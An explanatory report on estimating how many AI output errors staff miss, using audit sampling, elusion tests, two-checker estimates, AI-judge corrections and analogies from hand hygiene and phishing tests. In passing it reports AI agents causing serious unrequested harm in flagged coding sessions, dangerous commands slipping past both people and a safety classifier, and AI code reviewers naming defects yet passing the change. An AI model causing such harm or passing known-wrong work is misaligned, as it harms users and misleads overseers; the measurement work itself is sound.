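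The AUASB's Australian auditing standard allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare cases, after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. Managers may want to drop an embarrassing error from the count because a trainee made it in a busy week, but the outputs outside the sample probably include other trainees' mistakes from other busy weeks.

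### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose the invented firm audits 300 of its 10,000 monthly outputs and finds 12 errors. The estimated escape rate is 4%, or 400 escaped errors a month, close to the true 380. The 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. A larger sample would narrow it:

| Outputs audited | Errors found | 95% interval for the escape rate | Escaped errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
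| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 160 to 980 |
| 300 | 12 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 230 to 690 |
| 1,200 | 48 | 3.0% to 5.3% | 300 to 530 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many sampled outputs. The length of the list has almost no effect on the sample size needed unless the list is very short, as PCAOB also notes. A company with a million outputs a month therefore needs about the same sample as the invented firm, and a small office can't save much work by auditing the same percentage as a large one.

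#### When the auditor finds no errors

If 1% of the firm's outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without a single error would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An audit that finds no errors in 300 outputs is therefore good evidence that the escape rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. The general rule, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is:

upper limit of the 95% interval = 3 / number of outputs audited

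This is called the rule of three. The PCAOB gives a consistent example, in which an auditor who will tolerate a 5% failure rate can be reasonably satisfied by 60 items without a failure (3/60 = 5%). Two failures in 60 would be too many, although that is only 3.3%, because the true rate could easily be above 5%.

For the invented firm, an escape rate of 1% would still mean 100 errors a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, auditors would have to check 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

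### Sampling high-stakes output more heavily

Suppose 1,000 of the firm's 10,000 outputs are high-stakes, such as payments and doses. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 would not rule out an escape rate of about 10%.

The firm can instead draw 150 high-stakes outputs and 150 ordinary ones. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. As with planted errors of different severity, each group's result needs weighting by its share of all outputs:

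| | Share of all outputs | Audited | Errors found | Escape rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 10% | 150 | 3 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 150 | 6 | 4% | 3.6% |
| All | 100% | 300 | 9 | | 3.8% |

Without the weights, the overall rate would appear to be 3%. The interval for high-stakes outputs is now about 0.7% to 5.7%, but the margin of error for the overall rate grows from about 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

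For some outputs, any risk of missing an error is too great. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every such item and sample only from the rest. In a hospital, this could mean rechecking every AI-drafted chemotherapy dose but only a sample of appointment letters.

### How lawyers test the documents they discard

Lawyers already use a similar audit on a large scale. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents, which may be scattered among millions of irrelevant ones. Reviewers and software discard most of the collection. Lawyers then recheck a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the first review missed. They call this an elusion test. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, by the law firm Hunton, describes a case in which a court found such a test reasonable and proportionate. Sidley, another law firm, describes a patent dispute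 over a neck-worn fan in which an order required one party to run an elusion test.

A 2018 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out a detailed procedure. When software has helped with the review, the party draws three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review identified as relevant.
- 500 that human reviewers rejected.
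- 2,000 that the software excluded, so no person read them.

A lawyer who knows the case then reviews all 3,000 documents as a single set, without knowing which group each came from or what anyone decided about it before. Scaling each group's results up to the group's full size gives an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider how important the missed documents are.

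The share of discarded documents that are relevant says little about recall by itself. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The review discards 900,000, and 5% of those turn out to be relevant. That sounds like a small failure, but it amounts to 45,000 missed documents, so recall is only 55%. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.)

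The same mistake is easy to make with AI output. The invented firm's staff catch 24% of errors, not the 96.2% that a reader might infer from its escape rate of 3.8%. Most accepted outputs are right because the AI got them right.

Staff may also reject correct outputs, so counting every rejection as a caught error can overstate how many errors they caught. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discarded documents can overstate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant. In the invented firm, if 30 of the 120 rejected outputs were correct, staff would have caught only 90 errors.

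### Why flagged sessions give no overall rate

Convenient samples can produce precise figures that don't apply beyond the sample. For example, Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, described earlier, found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

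Neither percentage is a rate for all sessions. That would depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag and how much harm they overlook:

overall rate = share flagged × rate in flagged sessions + share not flagged × rate in the others

Anthropic reports only the rate in flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, and the other sessions contained no serious harm. The overall rates would be 0.063% with manual approval and 0.096% in auto mode, so auto mode would look worse. Auto mode sessions could well be flagged more often, since the agent works longer without stopping and has more chances to trigger a flag.

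Because users chose the mode themselves, the two groups may also contain different tasks. People may have avoided auto mode for work on live databases, where serious harm is most likely. Anthropic found a difference in the same direction at every level of severity, but either explanation could produce that pattern.

Regrading flagged sessions is a good way to find examples of serious harm, which a random sample would rarely include. To estimate an overall rate, Anthropic would also need a large random sample of unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flag 1% of manually approved sessions, the serious harm found there amounts to 0.063% of all manually approved sessions. Even if a sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions contained no serious harm, the rate among unflagged sessions could still be 0.15%, more than twice as high.

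### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors miss errors too. The PCAOB notes that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document, and examining every document wouldn't prevent that. The margin of error doesn't include this risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thorough the search was in drug trials, and the same question applies when an audit finds no errors.

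Suppose the firm's auditor recognises 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly faults 1% of correct ones. At the true error rate of 3.8%, a sample of 300 contains about 11 errors. The auditor finds nine of them and adds three false alarms, for a total of 12, or 4%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out.

Letting auditors reconsider their judgments can make the estimate worse. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that auditors first work without knowing the earlier decisions, then see them, reconsider any conflicts and log every change. But in an audit of accepted outputs, conflicts arise only when the auditor faults an output. Reconsidering only those outputs can remove errors from the count but never add any. In the example, it would remove the three false alarms and leave the missed errors uncounted, giving an estimate of 3%.

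*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoided this bias by using written rules to recheck the labels of all 90 code changes, not just those where an AI reviewer had disagreed with the original label. Eight labels changed from "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong". Similarly, a second auditor can recheck every output the first auditor faulted and a random sample of the others.

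### Estimating what two auditors both missed

If two auditors recheck the same outputs separately, the firm can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. This is the variant of Mills's method without planted errors, mentioned earlier, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes its use with two inspectors looking for defects. The formula is:

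estimated total = first auditor's count × second auditor's count / number that both found

Suppose two of the firm's auditors recheck the same 1,000 accepted outputs. Ana finds 30 errors. Ben finds 25, and Ana also finds 20 of those, or 80%. If she is equally good at finding the errors Ben missed, her 30 are about 80% of all the errors, so the total is about 37.5. Together they found 35 different errors, so they probably both missed two or three.

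Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands makes it possible to test the formula, because the true total is known. People refused 143 of the commands, the classifier blocked 937, and 137 were caught by both. The estimated total is:

143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978

This estimate is only 7% too low, but the percentage error is much larger for the commands that neither people nor the classifier caught. Together they caught 943 different commands, so the formula implies that about 35 got past both, but 110 actually did.

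The formula assumes that one checker's catches are unrelated to the other's. If that were true, people and the classifier would both have caught about 127 of the same commands. They both caught 137, probably because some commands were more obviously dangerous to both. Those ten extra shared catches lowered the formula's estimate of how many commands got through by two thirds.

This mistake is normally invisible because errors that both checkers miss appear in neither count. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that lists in public health and population studies often overlap more than chance predicts, which also makes the estimated totals too low. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) discusses the opposite case, a count of children seriously injured in road accidents in Northumbria, England. The two lists overlapped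 so little that the formula gave more than twice the number of cases observed, which the paper describes as a serious overestimate.

A firm should treat an estimate from two hurried auditors as a minimum, since both will tend to notice the same obvious errors. It should also give both auditors the same standard, so that they look for the same errors, and apply the formula separately to each type of error.

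### AI models as auditors

An AI model could recheck all 10,000 of the firm's outputs instead of 300. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) used AI checkers to study the development of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. AI models split Claude's 678 responses to its user into separate statements, and two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 3,900 of the most prominent ones. Both models could search the code, the project's history and its documents for evidence. Leith drew extra statements from the rarer types, as in the stratified sample above.

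A person then checked 200 verdicts that found a fault and 200 that didn't, and Leith calculated how much the corrections would change the results:

| Type of statement | Accurate, according to Claude | 95% interval | Change after the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 94.3% | 93.3% to 95.2% | None |
| Explanation of how the code works | 91.1% | 88.0% to 93.5% | −0.48 points |
| Diagnosis of a problem | 89.3% | 85.3% to 92.3% | +0.25 points |
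| Proposed fix | 79.4% | 76.2% to 82.2% | +0.60 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results were within about 1.6 points of Claude's for every type. Claude rated 23% of responses as containing at least one inaccurate statement, not counting proposed fixes.

The figure for proposed fixes shows why an audit needs a clear definition of an error. A proposal counts as inaccurate if the user decided not to adopt it, even if nothing was wrong with it. Without those proposals, accuracy is 93.4%. Except for the fixes, the study doesn't show which statements the user relied on, so its results are error rates for the AI's answers, not escape rates.

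The human check is also weaker evidence than the small changes suggest. Accuracy fell by 0.48 points, which matches changing two of the 418 verdicts on explanations, so Leith seems to have corrected only the verdicts that the person looked at. But the person checked only about 50 of the 381 explanations that Claude had passed, and errors in a sample have to be projected onto the unchecked items, as in a financial audit. If two of those 50 were wrong, about 15 of the 381 probably were, and accuracy would fall to about 88%, just below the published interval.

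#### Reviewers that named the defect and passed the code

Shen and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI auditors can miss a large share of errors. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) each reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All the changes had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong. Depending on the model and effort, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

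In 111 (38%) of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong change, the AI reviewer named the defect in its comments. Across all 495 reviews of wrong changes, reviewers named the defect in 257 (52%) but named it and rejected the change in only 146 (29%). An audit that records only "pass" or "fail" would lose much of what the AI found.

Some of these passes may have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues based their labels on stricter tests than the original ones, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, an AI model judged that the request didn't require what the failing test checked. The verdicts might therefore have been different under an instruction to fail any change that gives a wrong result, even in a case the request doesn't mention. AI models also decided which comments named the defect, and no person checked their decisions.

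Asking the same model again may not help. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, none of its verdicts changed. Two identical sets of verdicts would overlap completely, so the two-auditor formula would imply that nothing had been missed.

#### Correcting an AI auditor's count

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. People recheck some of the outputs to find out how often the AI auditor is wrong. Let F be the share of all outputs that the AI faults, s the share of wrong outputs that it faults, and a the share of correct outputs that it faults. Then:

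escape rate = (F − a) / (s − a)

Suppose an AI auditor faults 843 of the firm's 10,000 accepted outputs, or 8.43%. In a separate test, it faulted 70 of 100 outputs that experts knew were wrong (70%) and 12 of 200 that they knew were correct (6%). The corrected escape rate is (8.43% − 6%) / (70% − 6%), or 3.8%. The uncorrected rate is more than twice as high, mainly because a small share of the many correct outputs adds up to hundreds of false alarms.

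The corrected figure is right in this example, but it is very sensitive to a. If the AI had faulted eight of the 200 correct outputs instead of 12, the estimate would be 6.7%. With 16, it would be 0.7%. Either result could easily happen by chance, and the full margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 when experts audit 300 outputs at random. Lee and colleagues also find that the correction is more precise than human evaluation only under some conditions. They recommend a small pilot to decide how many correct and how many wrong examples people should check. When errors are rare, as in the invented firm, most of the examples checked should be correct ones.

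The firm can use its experts' time better by sorting the outputs by the AI's verdict and sampling each group:

| AI's verdict | Outputs | Rechecked by experts | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulted | 843 | 150 | 47 | 264 |
| Passed | 9,157 | 150 | 2 | 122 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 49 | 386 |

This gives an escape rate of about 3.9% with a margin of 1.8 points, slightly narrower than a simple random sample of the same size would give. The experts also find 49 errors that the firm can fix, instead of about 12. The second row is essential because the two errors in 150 passed outputs account for nearly a third of the estimated total.

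Lee and colleagues' formula is more useful when the firm wants to reuse human checks from an earlier month. It still works if the proportion of wrong outputs has changed since then, while some other methods become biased. But it requires s and a to stay the same, and they may change if staff start using the AI for a new kind of work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own diagnostic tests would not detect such a change.

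A correction based on a small human-checked sample can also be inaccurate. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference between two experimental conditions was 11.3 percentage points according to an automatic scorer and 7.0 according to the study's main rater. Correcting the scorer's figure with 48 reference ratings per condition reduced it to 3.2, which overshot the main rater's figure by 3.8 points, almost as much as the scorer's original error of 4.3.

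## Combining the measures into one estimate and keeping it reliable

An audit estimates how many errors got through. The firm can combine that estimate with the number of errors staff are known to have stopped to calculate a catch rate, which is the share of all errors that were stopped. It can then use surveys, logs and planted errors to test the result and find out why errors get through.

### The full calculation for the invented firm

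In one month, staff received 10,000 AI outputs, rejected 120 as wrong and accepted the other 9,880. The audit found 12 errors in 300 accepted outputs, or 4%. Then:

escaped errors = 4% × 9,880 ≈ 395

all wrong outputs = 395 + 120 = 515

catch rate = 120 / 515 ≈ 23%

At the lower end of the audit's interval (2.3%), about 230 errors escaped and staff caught 35% of all errors. At the upper end (6.9%), about 680 escaped and staff caught 15%.

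| Quantity | Source | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped errors a month | Audit | 395 | 230 to 680 |
| Wrong outputs before checking | Audit and recorded catches | 515 (5.2%) | 350 to 800 (3.5% to 8%) |
| Catch rate | Audit and recorded catches | 23% | 15% to 35% |
| Catch rate | 100 planted errors, 24 caught | 24% | 17% to 33% |
| Coverage of all outputs | Logs, validated on 300 outputs | 40% | 36% to 44% |
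| Detection rate | 40 planted errors that staff checked, 24 caught | 60% | 45% to 74% |

The survey figure doesn't fit the others. If staff checked 80% of wrong outputs and recognised the error in 60% of those, they would catch 48% of all errors. The 120 recorded catches would then imply 250 wrong outputs, of which staff missed 130. A sample of 300 accepted outputs would contain about four errors, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be less than one in 1,000.

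The audit and the planted errors give independent estimates of the catch rate, so the firm can average them. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two estimates and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors, which are about 4.3 percentage points for the planted errors and 5.1 for the audit. Then:

combined estimate = (p₁/s₁² + p₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

This gives 24%, with an interval of 17% to 30%. The firm should average the two estimates only if it has evidence that staff catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. Otherwise, the audit's range of 15% to 35% is safer to report.

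Both ranges account only for chance. If 30 of the 120 rejections were mistaken, the audit-based catch rate would drop to 19%, with a range of 12% to 28%. A larger audit would reduce the uncertainty due to chance. If it found 48 errors in 1,200 outputs and all 120 rejections were justified, the range would be 19% to 29%.

### What disagreement between the measures means

#### Staff catch planted errors much more often than the audit implies

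If staff catch 48 of the 100 planted errors (interval 38% to 58%) but the audit-based catch rate is still 23% (15% to 35%), the planted errors are probably too easy to catch. Mills's formula would then give only 130 escaped errors, about a third of the audit's 395. The firm should report the audit's figure and replace the planted errors with natural ones from past work.

The organization should first look for catches missing from its records. Someone who corrects a wrong figure without reporting it has caught an error, but a record of rejections won't include that catch. About 245 such corrections a month would raise the audit-based catch rate to 48% (365 of 760 errors). Comparing the AI's original text with the final version for a random sample of outputs would show whether staff make that many corrections.

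#### Logged coverage is high but the catch rate is low

If staff check 85% of outputs but catch only 20 of 100 planted errors, they catch about 24% of the errors in the outputs they check (20/85). Of 500 wrong outputs, they would check 425 and pass 325 of those. Making staff check the other 75 would catch only about 18 more errors. Changing the kind of check would help more, for example by requiring a comparison with the source instead of a read-through. The log may also count a source as checked when someone only opened it, which screen recordings can reveal.

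#### Logged coverage is low but few errors escape

Suppose the log records checks on 10% of outputs and the audit finds three errors in 300 (interval 0.3% to 2.9%). Either staff check outside the tool or the AI makes few mistakes. To tell which, the firm can audit another 300 outputs exactly as the AI produced them. If 15 of these are wrong, staff are removing about four fifths of the errors, so they must be checking somewhere. If only four are wrong, the AI is accurate and staff may be checking very little. In that case, if a later version is less accurate, staff may not notice.

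### What hospitals and phishing tests show

#### Hand hygiene

Hospitals have a similar problem measuring hand hygiene, since staff know when to disinfect their hands but often don't. Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues surveyed 318 doctors and nurses in six German hospitals for *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one’s hand hygiene compliance?* (2022). On average, doctors estimated that they disinfected their hands before 93% of tasks that must be sterile, such as changing a dressing. Observers at the same hospitals saw doctors do so 32% of the time. The survey and the observations may have covered different doctors, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large gap.

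Asking more specific questions barely helped. Doctors put their overall compliance at 87%, and their answers about five particular situations implied 84%.

The gap between reported and observed compliance also varies widely between workplaces. Lamping and colleagues cite a Thai study in which staff reported 82% compliance and observers saw 23%, and a German one in which staff reported 77% and observers saw 75%. A firm that used one of these studies to correct an 80% survey result could get 23% or 78%, depending on the study.

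Observation has its own bias, the Hawthorne effect, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, put sensors on the hand sanitiser dispensers in a German intensive care unit. Staff followed the rules 70% of the time while an observer was in the room, and the researchers estimate that they did so only 53% of the time otherwise. The true figure may be even lower, at about 47%. The researchers reduced the 70% by 24%, but average dispenser use was a third lower without an observer (2.6 uses per patient per hour, compared with 3.9). Dispenser use returned to its earlier level as soon as the observer left.

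In a São Paulo intensive care unit studied in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022), observers recorded 65% compliance, while sensors recorded 40% when no observer was present. When both recorded the same periods, the sensors gave a slightly higher figure, so undercounting by the sensors doesn't explain the difference. But the observers came for at most 15 minutes a day, while the sensors ran around the clock. Some of the difference may come from the time of day, especially as staff apparently never learned what the observers were recording.

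The effect of observation on hand hygiene varies too much for one hospital to use another's correction. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites differences of 7 to 16 percentage points between open and hidden observation in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points in later ones. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* suggests shorter observation periods, giving staff time to get used to observers, and comparing open observation with hidden observation or sensors. But hidden observation may not work for long, because staff eventually detect the observers, according to a commentary cited in *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices*.

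The invented firm relied partly on screen recordings to validate its logs. If being recorded inflated checking as much as Rahe and colleagues estimate for hand hygiene, true coverage would be about 30% instead of 40%. With a catch rate of 23%, the detection rate would then be about 77% instead of 58%, and lack of checking would account for even more of the problem.

#### Simulated phishing

Many employers send staff fake scam emails to see who clicks the links. These tests are much like planted errors, and their results depend heavily on how hard the emails are to recognise. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed ten such emails sent to 19,789 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy.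 That gap is about 17 times the effect of training, since staff who were trained after failing a test clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who weren't.

ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* quotes a researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who makes the same point. She warns that a vast improvement in the click rate probably means the test emails were too obvious.

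A firm can reduce this problem by rating the difficulty of its planted errors beforehand and keeping the mix of easy and hard ones constant. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested a rating scale that combines the number of visible clues in an email with how well its subject fits the recipient's work. Among 12,511 employees, 7% clicked on emails rated easy to detect and 15% on those rated hard. A similar scale for AI errors could combine how odd the error looks with how plausible it is in that kind of document.

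Phishing tests also show why a lack of failures is weak evidence of detection. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent 117,864 test emails to 14,733 employees. Employees clicked on 5.7% and reported about 9.4%. For the remaining 85% or so, nobody can tell whether the recipient recognised the scam or ignored the email. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later experiment with 4,554 employees, therefore rewarded people for reporting test emails, since a report shows that they noticed something. Likewise, a firm should count a planted error as caught only if someone identified it, not if the output just went unused.

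### How people respond to being measured

When managers judge people by a measure, those people can raise their scores without doing better work. Recent attempts to encourage AI use show how quickly this can happen. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described an employee-built leaderboard at Meta that ranked about 85,000 workers by how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they used. By July, another Fortune article (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon had dropped their internal tracking after employees set bots to work on useless tasks.

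People may inflate their figures even when they aren't trying to rank first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a Microsoft engineer who ran up token use to avoid being seen as using too little. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* explains that token counts are easy to game because they measure only what goes into the work. Dwell time is easy to game for the same reason.

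#### Padding dwell time

Suppose managers start scoring staff on dwell time, and staff respond by leaving windows open. The share of outputs accepted too fast to read falls from 45% to 15%, and the share with enough reading time but no visible check grows from 30% to 60%. If the estimate still uses the old validation rates, estimated coverage rises from 40% to 53%, although staff are checking no more than before.

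The firm can still use dwell time to sort outputs into groups, as long as managers don't score employees on it and researchers repeat the validation on 300 outputs twice a year. If the recording and interview for each output take 30 minutes of a researcher's time in total, each round takes 150 hours.

#### Recognising and sharing planted errors

Staff who find a planted error may warn their colleagues. If such warnings lead staff to catch 15 more of the 100 planted errors, the catch rate rises from 24% to 39%, and the total number of natural errors estimated by Mills's formula falls from 500 to about 308. To prevent this, the firm can use each planted error only once and spread the errors over several months. It can also compare catch rates early and late in each round, because a steady rise may mean that staff are warning each other. At 20 minutes each, writing, checking and registering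 290 new errors takes almost 100 hours.

An employer can also deliberately use the effect of announcing a test. *Initial Phishing Simulation* (Siedzik, 2019) describes an institution that announces a phishing campaign every month but sends only one email, to one random person. The announcement gets staff talking about phishing. This is only a second-hand anecdote, but it suggests an easy way to encourage checking.

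#### Avoiding the logged tools

Hospital staff have found ways around electronic monitoring. *Healthcare staff perceptions of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Elliott, Fetibegovic and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at a hospital that tracked hand hygiene with badges and room sensors. Some staff didn't wear the badges, and some removed or moved sensors, which made the data less complete. Among respondents who had used the system or worked where it was installed, 37% viewed it negatively and 48% didn't think it captured hand hygiene accurately. Only 13.5% of employees answered the survey, so these percentages may not represent all staff.

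Office workers can avoid monitoring more easily by using a private chatbot account. Suppose the invented firm's staff move 2,000 of their 10,000 outputs to private accounts and check only 10% of those. The share of logged outputs that are checked rises from 40% to 47.5%, although the share for all 10,000 outputs is still 40%.

The firm can detect private AI use by drawing its audit sample from finished work instead of the AI tool's log. But auditors will then spend time on work that involved no AI. If half of the finished documents were written without AI, they must examine 600 to get 300 written with it. An anonymous question about private AI use takes less time but relies on honest answers.

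### Privacy and discipline

Monitoring how people check AI output can reveal how fast they work, when they take breaks and what they look up. *Electronic Monitoring Systems for Hand Hygiene* notes that some hospital staff see hand-hygiene monitoring as a pretext for constant surveillance, distrust it and refuse to change their habits. Displaying people's scores can make this worse. *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities* describes a badge that shows how often a worker has disinfected their hands that day, and warns that it may cause stress or shame.

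A firm should collect only the data it needs for the estimate. It can log that someone opened a source without recording everything on their screen, and it can delete any recordings once researchers have coded them. In the experiment with 4,554 employees, the company replaced names with random identifiers before giving researchers the data, and participants could withdraw their data afterwards, which 14 did. The company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* let only a few security staff access the data and didn't store the passwords that people typed into the fake websites.

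This protection prevents anyone from linking a missed error to a person, so nobody can ask that person what happened. One solution is for someone outside management to hold the list of names and arrange interviews without telling managers who took part.

Firms should not use individual scores for discipline, partly because each reviewer sees only about six planted errors a month. In a firm with 50 reviewers who each have a 24% chance of catching an error, about ten would miss all six by chance. In Ho and colleagues' study, 56% of employees failed at least one phishing test in eight months, so a rule that punished a single failure would have punished more than half the staff.

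Punishment can also reduce the information a firm receives. CREST's *Phishing your staff* warns that fear of punishment can stop people reporting security incidents, and NCSC's *Phishing attacks* says organisations that seem to value an absence of reports encourage people to keep quiet. Someone who discovers an AI error after sending a document to a client should have every reason to report it.

Evidence suggests that mild consequences can improve behaviour. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, some employees who failed a test received an email, copied to their manager, warning that they would have to take training if they failed again. Among employees who failed at least once, 6.6% of those in this group clicked on all three test emails, compared with 15% in a group that received no warning or training. The reminder may have helped more than the threat, and employers can send reminders without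 telling managers who failed.

A promise not to use the scores may not be enough to reassure staff. Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but Fortune reports that several still worried about managers watching it. The promise is more credible if managers cannot see individual scores. They can still deal with serious negligence in real work through the firm's usual procedures.

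### A measurement programme

NPSA's *Don't Take the Bait* (2017), a British guide to phishing tests, advises employers to decide what they want to know and how they will use the data before they design anything. A small team usually needs to know whether too many errors are going uncaught, and a large organisation also needs to know where and why.

| | Team of ten, 2,000 outputs a month | Large organisation, 100,000 outputs a month |
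|---|---|---|
| Survey | One question per person each month about a recent output | 400 people twice a year, through an outside organisation |
| Logs and records | Every rejection or correction, with its reason | The same, plus validation on 300 outputs twice a year |
| Planted errors | None in the first year | 290 a quarter, one per reviewer where possible |
| Audit of accepted outputs | 25 a month | 1,200 a quarter, plus 300 high-stakes outputs |
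| Recheck of rejected outputs | 5 a month | 100 a quarter |

The small programme takes about ten hours a month if each recheck takes 20 minutes. Someone from another team should do the rechecking where possible. After a year, the team will have audited 300 outputs, enough to estimate a catch rate near 23% to within about 10 percentage points. Auditing fewer outputs would make the estimate too imprecise to be much use.

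Planted errors add little for such a team. Planting fifty in a year would give an interval of about 14% to 37%, no narrower than the audit's. Ten people who work together would also soon notice the planted errors and talk about them.

In the large organisation, rechecking work and writing errors to plant take about 630 hours a quarter, more than one full-time job. This gives the organisation a quarterly catch rate accurate to about 5 percentage points, and separate results for high-stakes work.

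Neither programme is good at detecting small improvements. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in phishing failures. A team of ten therefore can't tell from its own figures whether a training course has slightly improved its checking.

#### When to measure again

A regular schedule isn't enough if the work changes between rounds. Three kinds of change call for new measurements straight away:

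- **A new model.** Suppose recorded catches fall from 120 to 48 a month after an upgrade. The AI's error rate may have fallen from 5% to 2% while staff still catch 24% of errors. Or the error rate may still be 5% and staff now catch fewer than 10%. An audit of 300 accepted outputs would find about five errors in the first case and 14 in the second.
- **A new default.** A switch such as the one to auto mode makes old approval rates useless as a guide. Anthropic lets administrators fix the permission mode in Claude Code for their whole organisation. A company can use this to keep the old setting until it has measured a baseline, then switch departments over in random order.
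- **A new kind of task.** A catch rate for summaries may not apply to contracts. Before relying on it, the firm can audit 60 accepted contracts. If it finds no errors, the escape rate is probably below 5%, and if it finds several, the new task needs its own estimate.

### What a published figure must state

A statement such as "staff catch 23% of AI errors" leaves out most of what a reader needs to use the figure or compare it with another. The invented firm could publish this instead:

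| Information | The invented firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One AI output that a member of staff accepts or rejects as a whole |
| Denominator | About 515 wrong outputs, estimated from 9,880 accepted and 120 rejected in one month |
| Depth of check | Any check that led staff to reject a wrong output; separately, staff compared about 40% of all outputs with a source or tested them |
| Error rate | 5.2% before checking and 4% among accepted outputs |
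| Interval and sample | Catch rate of 15% to 35%, from an audit of 300 accepted outputs |
| Conditions | The month, the AI model and its settings, and the kinds of task |
| Who measured, and their interest | The firm's own auditors, who report to the manager responsible for introducing the AI |

The last entry matters even when nobody has a commercial interest in the result. Rahe and colleagues report 70% compliance, based on observations by a trained student. In the same intensive care unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% over the years, perhaps because staff behaved better in front of someone they recognised.

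Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers meets part of this standard. The company gives the unit and the counts, and readers know that it sells the product that did better. But it leaves out the dangerous commands and the testers' refusal rate for harmless ones. Anthropic is more careful elsewhere in the same announcement, where it reports that its classifier missed 7% of artificial attacks and warns readers not to treat this as the miss rate in real use.
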